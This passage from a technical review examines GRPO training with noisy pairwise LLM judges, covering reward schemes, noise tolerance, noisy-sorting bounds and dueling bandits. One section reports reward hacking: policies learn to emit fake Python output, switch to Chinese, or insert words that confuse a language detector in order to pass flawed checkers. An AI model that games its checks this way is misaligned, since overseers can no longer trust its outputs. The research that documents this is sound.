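Full-rank rewards train the policy to produce more answers like the top half and fewer like the bottom half. Most sign errors occur on D and E, whose advantages are small, so they do little damage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern for noisy scores, where noise flips the sign of an answer's advantage more easily the closer the answer is to the group mean.

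Winner-only rewards penalize B, the second-best answer, as much as H, the worst, so the policy learns nothing about the differences among the seven losing answers. The update therefore depends entirely on picking the right winner. In a three-round knockout, the judge that is right in 80% of comparisons picks A, the best answer, only 51% of the time. On average, an answer is reinforced only if it wins more than one in eight of its groups.

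Concentrating on the best answers makes more sense if users will sample several answers and keep the best. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives weights for this case. It multiplies each answer's advantage by $N(P_{<y})^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $P_{<y}$ is the chance that a random answer gets a lower reward. With $N=8$ and $P_{<y}$ estimated from the group, the weights for A to D are about 3.1, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.06. Weak answers therefore have almost no effect on the update, whereas winner-only GRPO lowers the probability of all of them.

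A related experiment in the same paper shows that such training can lower a model's success rate on a single attempt. Ousherovitch and Tewari used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. Its success rate over 64 attempts was 67.6%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its success rate on a single attempt was 13.5%, compared with 15.8%.

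If the policy will give just one answer, full-rank rewards are the more natural choice, and some evidence suggests they work without information about how far apart the answers are. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) kept only the order of a reward model's scores and assigned evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2 in groups of eight. In a summarization task, the largest policy took 100 steps to reach the validation reward that ordinary GRPO had at the end of its run. Part of this speed may come from larger updates, because the +2 to −2 scale makes every advantage 31% larger than standardized ranks would.

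### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO with a checker that passes or fails each answer. Let $J$ be the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. If $p$ is the policy's chance of producing a bad answer, then in their simplified model

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad answers become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. For a checker that errs at random with probability $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor that shrinks win rates.

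The model predicts that random errors delay learning, sometimes by a lot, but do not change the performance eventually reached. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the share of bad answers to a quarter if the checker is perfect, but only to half if it sometimes rejects good answers. Noise therefore lowers the performance reached within a fixed training budget.

Experiments confirm that training can tolerate many random errors, but how many depends on which errors occur together. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and inverted the rewards of whole groups at random. The average result stayed within one point of the result with clean rewards at inversion rates up to 20%, and within two points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%.

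Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so if a fraction $e$ of groups is inverted, the update on average keeps its direction and is multiplied by $1-2e$. Errors on individual answers also change the relations among answers in a group. At a 10% rate, these errors lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.884 to 0.835 for GLM4 9B, although each noisy figure comes from only one or two runs. Group inversions at the same rate gave 0.883 and 0.895, respectively. A comparison judge's errors also change the relations within a group, so training probably tolerates them less well than inverted groups.

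*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards and finds similarly uneven results. Wrong rewards on 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's mathematics score only from 75.85 to 72.02, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. In another study, independent errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a third study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. That study did not test comparisons, but its results are a reason not to assume that a judge with 80% accuracy is good enough.

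Yu's moon-landing experiment tests comparisons directly. When about 25% of comparisons were wrong regardless of the gap between the two options, the score fell from 262 to 70 and varied widely between runs. When the same error rate was concentrated on near ties, the score was 258. Even with the independent errors, the score recovered to 259 when a second network predicted each comparison's outcome from the lander's situation and the prediction was subtracted from the actual outcome. Subtracting the prediction reduces noise without changing the expected update, which suggests that noise had caused the low score.

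### Errors that favour the same answers every time

A judge can make fewer errors than the 80% judge and still train the policy toward the wrong behavior. Suppose it ranks A to H perfectly, except that it always prefers F because of F's confident tone. It then gets five of the 28 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 82%, and F receives the top advantage of +1.53 instead of −0.65. The most confident answer in every other group also receives the top advantage, so training on more groups reinforces the confident tone.

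Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without the errors, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the policy began its answers with it but mostly kept its correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

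The difference depended mostly on how often the policy produced a trigger before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right or wrong. Triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, but mostly disappeared during training if they were rare.

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. Training leveled off with a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors of this kind at the start but trained a worse policy. A third checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and so rejected almost all answers at first, but it only delayed training. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

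These experiments used pass-or-fail rewards. Rewards from comparisons may behave differently once every answer contains the trigger. A checker would then pass every answer, but a judge comparing answers would still have to choose between them and may go back to judging their quality.

### Three tests of a cheaper scheme

The quickest test measures how closely a scheme reproduces the ranking from all pairs, which Zhang and colleagues use as the "gold standard" for tournaments with fewer comparisons. The test needs no human labels and shows how much information a scheme loses by skipping pairs, but it treats the judge's errors as correct. In the running example, even the true order would have a correlation of only about 0.79 with the win rates from one round-robin. A scheme that reuses some of the same verdicts could score higher because it repeats their errors. A scheme could also pass even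 though its ranking reflects the judge's preference for long answers.

Measuring agreement with a better evaluator, such as human experts or a stronger model, can reveal those shared errors. This agreement has to be measured among answers to the same prompt, because GRPO removes differences between prompts. In Landesberg's data from Chatbot Arena, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the best of four answers by these scores captured 21% of the possible gain.

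Even good agreement within prompts does not guarantee a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly, if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The proof does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small gaps but cannot separate exact ties. A scheme that rewards only the top answer could also identify the best answer every time and still penalize the second-best. Agreement can also fall during training, as the policy starts to produce answers that the evaluator never checked.

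The trained policy's performance matters most, and a ranking scheme can produce a strong policy without matching the all-pairs ranking. Yang and colleagues trained one policy with a tournament that used 21 judge calls per prompt and another with all 28 pairs. The tournament policy scored 6.03 points higher on research reports. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar mismatch with reference labels. A checklist judge agreed with the labels less often than specialized reward models did, but it trained better policies.

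Testing trained policies is expensive, and detecting small differences between them takes many runs. With three to six runs per setting, Plesner and colleagues could only narrow the effect of 20% group noise to somewhere between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8. A scheme that uses fewer comparisons and finishes one point behind all-pairs comparison in a single run may therefore be just as good or clearly worse.

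## How few noisy comparisons are enough to rank a set of answers?

A judge that never errs doesn't have to compare all 28 pairs among eight answers. If A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Sorting algorithms use this and need about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons, which is 24 for eight answers. The best sorting method needs only 16, but the formula shows how the number grows. It gives 14% fewer comparisons than judging all pairs for eight answers, 47% fewer for 16 and 81% fewer for 64.

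A noisy judge needs more calls, because some have to go to catching errors. For a judge that errs with the same probability $p$ on every pair, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* gives the exact number for large $n$:

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)}+\frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right)n\log_2 n$$

Here $I(p)$ is the information in one verdict, which is 1 bit for a perfect judge and 0.28 bits for the 80% judge. The first term accounts for the comparisons needed to find the order, and the second for those needed to confirm that neighbours are in the right order. For the 80% judge, the bracket comes to 4.43.

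| Answers | All pairs, one call each | $n\log_2 n$ | Near-certain order, 80% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 24 | 106 |
| 16 | 120 | 64 | 283 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 384 | 1,701 |
| 256 | 32,640 | 2,048 | 9,072 |

The figure for eight answers is rough, since the formula is exact only in the limit. But eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and telling them apart takes 15.3 bits. At 0.28 bits per verdict, even a perfectly efficient scheme would need about 55 calls. One round-robin takes 28 calls and leaves many neighbouring answers in the wrong order, so the second and fourth columns count calls for different results. Finding the near-certain order takes fewer calls than a round-robin only above about 50 answers.

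All the results in this section assume that repeated calls make independent errors. For a judge with persistent errors they are too optimistic.

The number of calls also depends on the goal. In the table below, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that lets one answer take another's place if it would win at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ of their comparisons. The gap $g_i$ is the distance from answer $i$'s Borda score (its average chance of beating an opponent) to the nearest score in another tier. The gap $\Delta_i$ is the judge's accuracy minus one half when it compares answer $i$ with its closest rival. The formulas omit constants and some very slowly growing terms.

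| Goal | Judge calls | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, within $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | Strong stochastic transitivity and a triangle inequality |
| Top $k$, within $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$ | The same |
| Tiers of fixed sizes | $\log\frac{n}{\delta}\sum_i \frac{1}{g_i^2}$ | Only that scores differ at the tier borders |
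| Complete order | $\log\frac{n}{\delta}\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$ | A true order in which the better answer usually wins |

An answer's edge over another is its probability of winning the comparison minus one half. Under the triangle inequality, A's edge over C is at most A's edge over B plus B's edge over C. Bradley-Terry satisfies both conditions in the first row.

### The best answer

With a perfect judge, finding the best of $n$ answers takes $n-1$ comparisons, because every other answer has to lose once. Noise multiplies this number but leaves it proportional to $n$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, prove that as the permitted failure rate shrinks, the number of calls approaches

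$$\frac{n\,\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For the 80% judge and a 5% failure rate, that is about 29 calls for eight answers and 230 for 64, or 3.6 calls per answer in both cases.

The number of judge calls must grow at least linearly with the number of answers, because an answer that the judge has hardly compared could still be the best one. Every answer therefore needs some minimum number of calls. Linear growth is also achievable, because most answers need only enough calls to rule them out. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues finds the best of a small random sample, then compares every other answer with that winner. Few answers survive, so choosing among them adds relatively few calls.

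*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar et al., 2017) uses a knockout tournament to keep the number of comparisons linear in the number of answers. Each round has half as many matches as the one before, so the algorithm can repeat comparisons more often in later rounds without raising the total much. With eight answers, three votes per match in the first round, five in the second and seven in the final add up to 29 calls. A judge that is right 80% of the time then picks the best answer 82% of the time, compared with 51% when each match gets a single vote, which takes seven calls.

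These savings depend on the assumptions. Falahatgar and colleagues note that if the win probabilities can follow any pattern, finding even an approximate maximum takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a judge helps choose among system prompts and other settings for a deployed model. It assumes only that one candidate beats each of the others more than half of the time. In theory, the judge then needs to compare each losing candidate only with the one that beats it most often. If the win rate in each of these comparisons is 80%, the paper's lower bound for eight candidates and a 5% failure rate is 96 calls. That is more than three times the figure from Zhu and colleagues' formula, which assumes a true order and a known error rate. Which opponent beats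 each candidate most often isn't known in advance, so without further assumptions the paper's algorithm begins by comparing every pair.

### The top k

Splitting eight answers into a top four and a bottom four would determine the sign of every advantage under full-rank rewards. In *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) adapt the classic Quick Select algorithm to find the top $k$ answers (here, $k = 4$). The algorithm picks a random answer as a pivot and compares every other answer with it several times. It then sorts the answers into a top pile that is clearly better than the pivot, a middle pile that is too close to call, and a bottom pile that is clearly worse. If the top pile holds more than $k$ answers, the algorithm repeats the procedure inside it. If the top and middle piles together hold fewer than $k$, it keeps both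 and looks for the rest in the bottom pile. Otherwise, it keeps the top pile and fills any remaining places with answers from the middle pile.

In theory, selecting four answers instead of one takes only slightly more comparisons. With a 5% failure rate, the logarithm in the formula rises from 3.0 to 4.4.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to identify the exact top $k$ with the fewest judge calls when win probabilities depend on differences in hidden strength. Any mistake reverses at least one pair with one answer in the true top $k$ and one outside it. There are $k(n-k)$ such pairs, or 16 of the 28 when $n=8$ and $k=4$. The algorithm repeatedly chooses the comparisons that best reduce the risk of reversing the pairs most likely to be reversed. It can also use graded verdicts, such as "much better". As $\delta$ approaches zero,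 its expected number of calls matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant. We can infer little from this about a budget of a few dozen calls, where $\delta$ is far from zero.

### Sorting into tiers, step by step

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, give an algorithm that makes almost no assumptions about the judge. The user chooses the tier sizes, from a simple top and bottom half to eight tiers of one answer each, which is a complete order. The algorithm then works in rounds:

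1. It compares every answer that has no tier yet with one opponent, drawn at random from all the others, including those already placed.
2. It updates each answer's share of wins. Because opponents are random, this share is an unbiased estimate of the Borda score.
3. It sorts the unplaced answers by estimated score and computes a margin of error for round $t$:
$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(125\,n\log(1.12\,t)/\delta\right)}{t}}$$
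4. It places an answer in a tier if the estimate is more than $4\alpha_t$ above the best unplaced answer that belongs below the tier, and more than $4\alpha_t$ below the worst unplaced answer that belongs above it.
5. Placed answers get no more rounds of their own, and the algorithm stops when every answer has a tier.

Choosing opponents at random avoids the distortion in rewards that appears when winners are paired with other winners, because an answer's opponents don't depend on its record. The algorithm adapts only how many comparisons each answer gets.

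In the running example, the 80% judge gives A to H Borda scores from 0.80 to 0.20, with neighbours 0.086 apart. Suppose the goal is to separate the top four from the bottom four, and let $g_i$ be the gap between answer $i$'s score and the nearest score in the other group. The number of comparisons an answer needs scales with $1/g_i^2$. A's gap is four steps and D's is one, so D needs about 16 times as many comparisons as A. D and E together account for 70% of $\sum_i 1/g_i^2$.

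The algorithm needs far more comparisons than a training budget allows. With a 5% failure rate and the margin above, A would need about 1,600 rounds before the algorithm placed it. Heckel and colleagues say their constants are very conservative, and in simulations the algorithm stayed within the permitted error rate with a much smaller margin. Even with the smaller margin, separating the two halves of the running example would take more than 2,000 calls.

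### Active and passive selection

A passive scheme fixes its comparisons in advance, so it compares answer A as often as answer D. Finding the top $k$ of $n$ answers by counting wins over random pairs takes about $n\log n/g^2$ judge calls, where $g$ is the score gap at the border between ranks $k$ and $k+1$. The active algorithm replaces $n/g^2$ with the sum of $1/g_i^2$, where $g_i$ is answer $i$'s score gap to the border. This sum is much smaller than $n/g^2$ if most answers are far from the border.

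When scores are evenly spaced and the task is to split the answers into a top half and a bottom half, the active algorithm needs about 2.8 times fewer calls with eight answers and 20 times fewer with 64, ignoring logarithmic factors. It saves no calls if the top answers all tie with one another and the bottom answers do too. It also saves none, apart from possible logarithmic factors, when the task is to rank evenly spaced answers completely, because every answer then has an equally close neighbour. The algorithm is therefore a poor fit for full-rank rewards, which use the complete order.

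Group size also matters in experiments. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, had GPT-5 nano judge which of two data features would give a more interesting prediction rule, and ranked sets of five and seven features. With 8 to 256 comparisons, Heckel and colleagues' algorithm estimated the Borda scores about as accurately as simple win counting. Many pairs stayed unresolved, and the algorithm was hard to run in parallel because each round depends on the last. By contrast, Ren and colleagues cite a 2013 crowdsourcing study by Chen and colleagues, in which active ranking used 3% of the comparisons that passive ranking used and did almost as well.

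### Does assuming Bradley-Terry help?

Bradley-Terry lets an algorithm infer the result of A against C from A's and C's results against others, so it might seem to save many calls. Heckel and colleagues prove that it saves at most a logarithmic factor if all win probabilities stay within fixed bounds away from 0 and 1. Even an algorithm that knows the model is exactly right needs at least

$$c\,\log\frac{1}{2\delta}\,\sum_i\frac{1}{g_i^2}$$

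calls, which is the same sum that their assumption-free algorithm needs, without the extra logarithms. The intuition is that close answers in such a model win almost equally often against everyone, and a direct comparison between them is not much more informative.

The constant $c$ depends heavily on the bounds. For Bradley-Terry, it is 0.164 if every win probability lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if the range is 25% to 75%. The same formula gives about 0.0009 for 5% to 95%. The theorem therefore rules out very little for a judge that is nearly certain about some pairs, as GPT-5 was on Landesberg's largest quality differences.

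In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needed fewer comparisons to find the best item than two algorithms designed for models like Bradley-Terry, except when some win probabilities were close to 1. When the researchers replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the two specialised algorithms needed far more comparisons and often returned the wrong item. Language-model judges produce cycles, which Bradley-Terry can't represent, so a system that relies on that model risks the same failure.

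Comparing answers directly can also beat Borda scores when the judge is equally accurate on every pair, as the 80% judge is. No Bradley-Terry model allows this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Comparing A with B directly identifies the better answer 80% of the time, whereas their Borda scores differ by only 0.086. With more answers, that difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, calculate that ordering all the answers by Borda score then takes at least on the order of $n^3\log n$ calls. Comparing neighbours directly reduces this to the order of $n\log n$.

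### The complete order, and the price of near ties

The algorithm in that 2019 paper inserts answers one at a time into a sorted list. It compares each new answer with one near the middle, moves to the better or worse half, and repeats. At each later step it also checks that the answer still belongs in the current part of the list, and backs up if the check fails, so it can recover from a wrong verdict. The gap in quality between the new answer and its neighbours is unknown, so the algorithm first assumes a large gap, which allows a quick attempt, and tries again with a smaller one if the result is unclear.

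With high probability, the number of calls is at most of the order

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

Ren and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form under strong stochastic transitivity and mild technical conditions, so no algorithm with the same guarantee can do much better. The square in the denominator makes near ties expensive:

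| Judge's accuracy on the closest rival | $\Delta_i$ | $1/\Delta_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 400 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

If the judge is right 80% of the time on each of the 28 pairs, the eight terms add up to 89. If its accuracy falls to 55% on D against E alone, the sum rises to 867, and the terms for those two answers make up 92% of it. At 51%, they make up more than 99%. An algorithm that must find the complete order therefore uses nearly all its comparisons on the two answers whose order matters least for the policy.

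Asking the judge to pick the best of several answers at once does not avoid the need for so many queries. Ren and colleagues extend Bradley-Terry to larger sets and find the same lower bound, up to constants, as for pairs. Larger sets reduce the number of queries needed for a complete order only when the judge is almost always right, and only by a factor of $\log m$ for sets of $m$ answers.

Some published results seem to give a complete ranking with a number of queries that grows only linearly with $n$. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) explains that one such result, by Saha and Gopalan, uses a definition of error that barely counts mistakes among weak items. Suppose each answer's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and the strengths are 1 for the best answer and 0.004 and 0.002 for the two worst. The 0.004 answer beats the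 0.002 answer in two thirds of their comparisons, but swapping them counts as an error of only 0.002. Full-rank rewards depend on that order because the lower half of the group supplies the negative advantages.

### What an approximate ranking saves

Tolerating small errors limits how many judge calls near ties need. Falahatgar and colleagues accept a ranking if the judge gets each misplaced pair right at most $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the time. Their algorithm needs only slightly more than $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ calls, which is the order of the lower bound. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pair that the judge gets right 51% of the time needs about as many calls as a pair at 60%, so its term in the table falls from 10,000 to 100.

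Another option is to accept a few answers in the wrong tier. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for the top $k$ of $n$ items but allow $h$ of the selected items to be wrong. Their algorithm identifies $k-h$ items that clearly belong at the top and $n-k-h$ that clearly belong at the bottom, then splits the rest arbitrarily. When scores are roughly evenly spaced, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about $h$. They confirmed the pattern in simulations that selected the top 35 of 263 proposals for New York City, based on survey scores.

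In the running example, allowing one mistake in the top four means that either D or E can be placed there. This reduces the sum of inverse squared gaps to less than a quarter of its original value. It does little harm to training, because the two answers have advantages of only +0.22 and −0.22.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* cites a related guarantee for a judge whose errors are persistent. An algorithm that runs in time proportional to $n\log n$ keeps the total displacement of all items proportional to $n$, so the average item is a constant number of places from its true position, however large the group. The guarantee requires an error rate below one in 16, so it does not cover the 80% judge, which errs one time in five.

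### A budget for training

High-confidence guarantees apply to each ranking separately, but training only requires that rankings favor the better answers on average. Ranking many groups of answers roughly can therefore be better than ranking a few groups accurately.

To calculate how much better, suppose one answer in each group has a trait that slightly improves it, such as checking opening hours in an itinerary. Training has to detect that answers with this trait earn a higher average reward. The 80% judge shrinks the trait's effect on the win rate to 0.6 of its true size and adds noise, so for detecting the effect, one group ranked by a full round-robin is equivalent to 0.63 of a perfectly ranked group. Comparing each answer with only three random opponents lowers this to 0.37. The table gives the results for 1,000 judge calls.

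| Scheme for groups of eight | Calls per group | Groups ranked | Worth in perfectly ranked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain order | 106 | 9 | 9 |
| All pairs, one call each | 28 | 36 | 22 |
| Three random opponents each | 12 | 83 | 31 |

The near-certain order is by far the least efficient use of judge calls. The sparsest scheme is best only if the compute needed to generate answers is ignored, because it needs 667 answers, compared with 286 for all pairs and 75 for the near-certain order. When the policy's answers are long and take a lot of compute to generate, extra comparisons within a group may be a more efficient way to gain information. The calculation also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and it assumes random errors, so it does not account for biases that favour the same trait in every group.

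Rules that stop only when the ranking is certain also delay training. They run longest on groups whose answers are nearly equal, and a good policy produces many such groups. The training step then has to wait for the groups the policy learns least from. A fixed number of calls per group avoids this delay, and if the system chooses the pairs in advance, it can send all the calls to the judge at once.

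For groups of eight, adaptive selection can guarantee a saving of at most 12 of the 28 calls, even with a perfect judge, and it gives up some parallelism. With 64 answers, choosing pairs well could save far more, because the gap is between 384 and 2,016 comparisons.

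## What do dueling bandits do, and do they choose better comparisons for a reward model?

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses which pairs to compare to find the best option while using poor ones as rarely as possible. That aim suits a product with live users, but not a rollout group, where the policy also learns from the weak answers. Researchers have mostly used these algorithms to choose which pairs to label for a reward model, which learns from labelled comparisons to score one answer at a time. Even for that purpose, the standard algorithms did worse than random selection in a broad test, while rules that pair a strong answer with a weak one led to much better policies.

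### The problem and its regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options, $i$ and $j$, and sees only which one wins. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$ that the learner doesn't know.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, assume that one option, here called A, beats every other more than half of the time. The regret of comparing $i$ with $j$ is then

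$$r=\tfrac12\left[\left(p_{Ai}-\tfrac12\right)+\left(p_{Aj}-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

With the 80% judge, comparing A with B has a regret of 0.15, comparing B with C has a regret of 0.30, and comparing A with itself has a regret of zero. Comparing A with itself provides no information, but this definition of regret makes sense in the application Zoghi and colleagues tested, choosing among ranking functions for a search engine. Once the learner has found the best function, users should get results only from that function.

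*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines regret through hidden rewards instead of win probabilities, and distinguishes two versions. Average regret is the gap between the best option's reward and the mean reward of the two chosen options. Weak regret uses only the higher of the two rewards, so comparing the best option with the worst has no weak regret.

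An algorithm is good if its total regret grows slowly with the number of comparisons $T$. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), no algorithm can keep regret below the order of $n\log T$ for $n$ options. An algorithm must keep making some poor comparisons in case it was wrong about the winner, but it can make them less and less often.

### One round of two algorithms

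Suppose the judge has made 60 comparisons among three answers, A, B and C. A has won 20 of 30 against B and 17 of 20 against C, and B has won 8 of 10 against C.

Relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, gives every answer the benefit of the doubt. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, the optimistic estimate of $i$'s chance against $j$ at comparison $t$ is

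$$u_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}$$

The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the judge compares the pair more often. The estimates below use $\alpha=0.51$ (the theory requires more than one half) and $t=61$. An answer's estimate against itself is always one half, and a value above 1 means that the judge has compared the pair too few times to rule anything out.

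| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It keeps as possible champions the answers whose estimates are all at least one half. C drops out, because even its optimistic chance against A is only 0.47.
2. It picks a champion at random from the remaining answers, A and B.
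3. It picks as challenger the answer with the highest estimate against the champion. If A is the champion, the challenger is B, with 0.60. If B is the champion, the challenger is A, with 0.93.
4. The judge compares the two, and the algorithm updates the tally.

Either way, the algorithm compares A with B next. C's bonus grows with $\ln t$, so C can become a possible champion again, and it does so at the 122nd comparison if it isn't compared with A before then. If B's estimate against A falls below one half, A becomes its own strongest challenger, and the algorithm compares A with itself.

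Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replace most of this optimism with random draws. For each pair, their algorithm keeps a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each win probability is given the results so far. A round has four steps:

1. Using the same optimistic estimates, the algorithm counts how many opponents each answer could plausibly beat, and keeps the answers with the highest count. A and B could each beat two opponents and C only one, so C drops out.
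2. It draws a win probability for every pair. For A against B, the draw comes from a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 11 (A's wins and losses, plus one each). The first candidate is the remaining answer that beats the most opponents in these draws.
3. It makes a fresh draw of each answer's chance of beating the first candidate, whose own chance against itself is fixed at one half. The answer with the highest draw becomes the second candidate. The algorithm skips answers that almost certainly beat the first candidate, since comparing them would add little.
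4. The judge compares the two candidates, and the algorithm updates the tally.

With these results, the algorithm picks A as the first candidate about 96% of the time. B's second draw then exceeds one half only about 4% of the time, so the algorithm compares A with itself in about 93% of cases. RUCB would still compare A with B.

Without the elimination in the first step, random draws could make the wrong candidate look strongest for a long time. In an example from Wu and Liu, this candidate is B, which loses narrowly to A but always beats the rest, while A beats everyone 50.1% of the time. B is eliminated once the optimistic estimate shows that it can't beat A.

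When one option beats all the others, the regret of double Thompson sampling is at most of the order $n\log T+n^2\log\log T$. When there are several equally good winners, its regret grows with their number, because it breaks ties at random and so keeps exploring all the potential winners, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018).

### Why low regret is the wrong goal for a rollout group

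A dueling bandit stops comparing an answer once that answer is unlikely to be the best. In the running example, it could establish that E, F, G and H all lose to A without learning the order of those four, which full-rank rewards need. An algorithm that minimizes regret is designed to spend few comparisons on weak answers, so it measures them poorly.

With a typical training budget, RUCB doesn't get that far. After 28 comparisons among eight answers, it excludes an answer only if that answer has lost at least seven times in a row to the same opponent. Zoghi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons of any pair, except the winner with itself, eventually grows only logarithmically. But with $\alpha=1$, eight answers and a 5% failure rate, their cap on each pair is never below 3,840 comparisons.

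Zoghi and colleagues also point out that a learner needs no special dueling method if its objective is average win probability, the quantity that win-rate rewards estimate. It can run an ordinary bandit algorithm and compare each option it picks with a random opponent.

Regret also penalizes showing bad answers, which does no harm in training because a judge model reads them instead of a user. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats training and deployment differently. In deployment, users see both answers, so the algorithm picks the most uncertain pair among the answers that could still be best. In training, only the final model matters, so the algorithm picks the most uncertain pair among all the answers.

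### Spending comparisons on a reusable scorer

Adaptive selection is more useful for choosing which comparisons to label for a reward model, because each label can improve the scores of many later answers. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the reward model to give higher scores to the answers that won their comparisons. The trained model then scores each new answer in a single pass.

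In the earlier 1,000-step example, comparing all pairs in one order took 448,000 judge calls. A reward model trained on 60,000 labelled pairs would need 13% as many comparisons, and one trained on 10,000 would need about 2%. The reward model would still have to score 128,000 answers, but a small network can do this with much less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

Theory doesn't fully settle which pairs to label. The training rule of Li and colleagues describes each answer by a list of features $\phi$ from the last layer of a language model, and labels the pair with the largest

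$$\lVert\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\rVert_{H^{-1}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $a'$ are the answers, and the matrix $H$ records which feature differences earlier labels have covered. A pair scores highly if its answers differ in a way that the labels so far say little about.

A judge's verdict can be less useful when the two answers differ greatly in quality. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, analyze pairs that a reward model already separates with confidence. The model's estimate of the quality gap may still be far from the true gap, but both gaps predict nearly the same win probability, so the verdict does little to correct the error. Under Bradley-Terry, the win probability $p$ changes with the quality gap at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. This suggests comparing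 answers of similar quality, but experiments have often had better results with pairs that are far apart.

### Nine ways to choose a pair

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. Each rule then picked two answers per prompt, and the better one became the "chosen" answer and the other the "rejected" one.

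Five of the rules rely on a model that estimates how good an answer is and how uncertain that estimate is. Melikidze and colleagues attached 20 small networks to a frozen reward model with four billion parameters. The mean of the 20 scores is the estimated reward $r$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty. The rules use the range from $r-\beta\sigma$ to $r+\beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ is 1 or 2. After every 64 prompts, the 20 networks train on the labels collected so far, so later choices depend on earlier labels.

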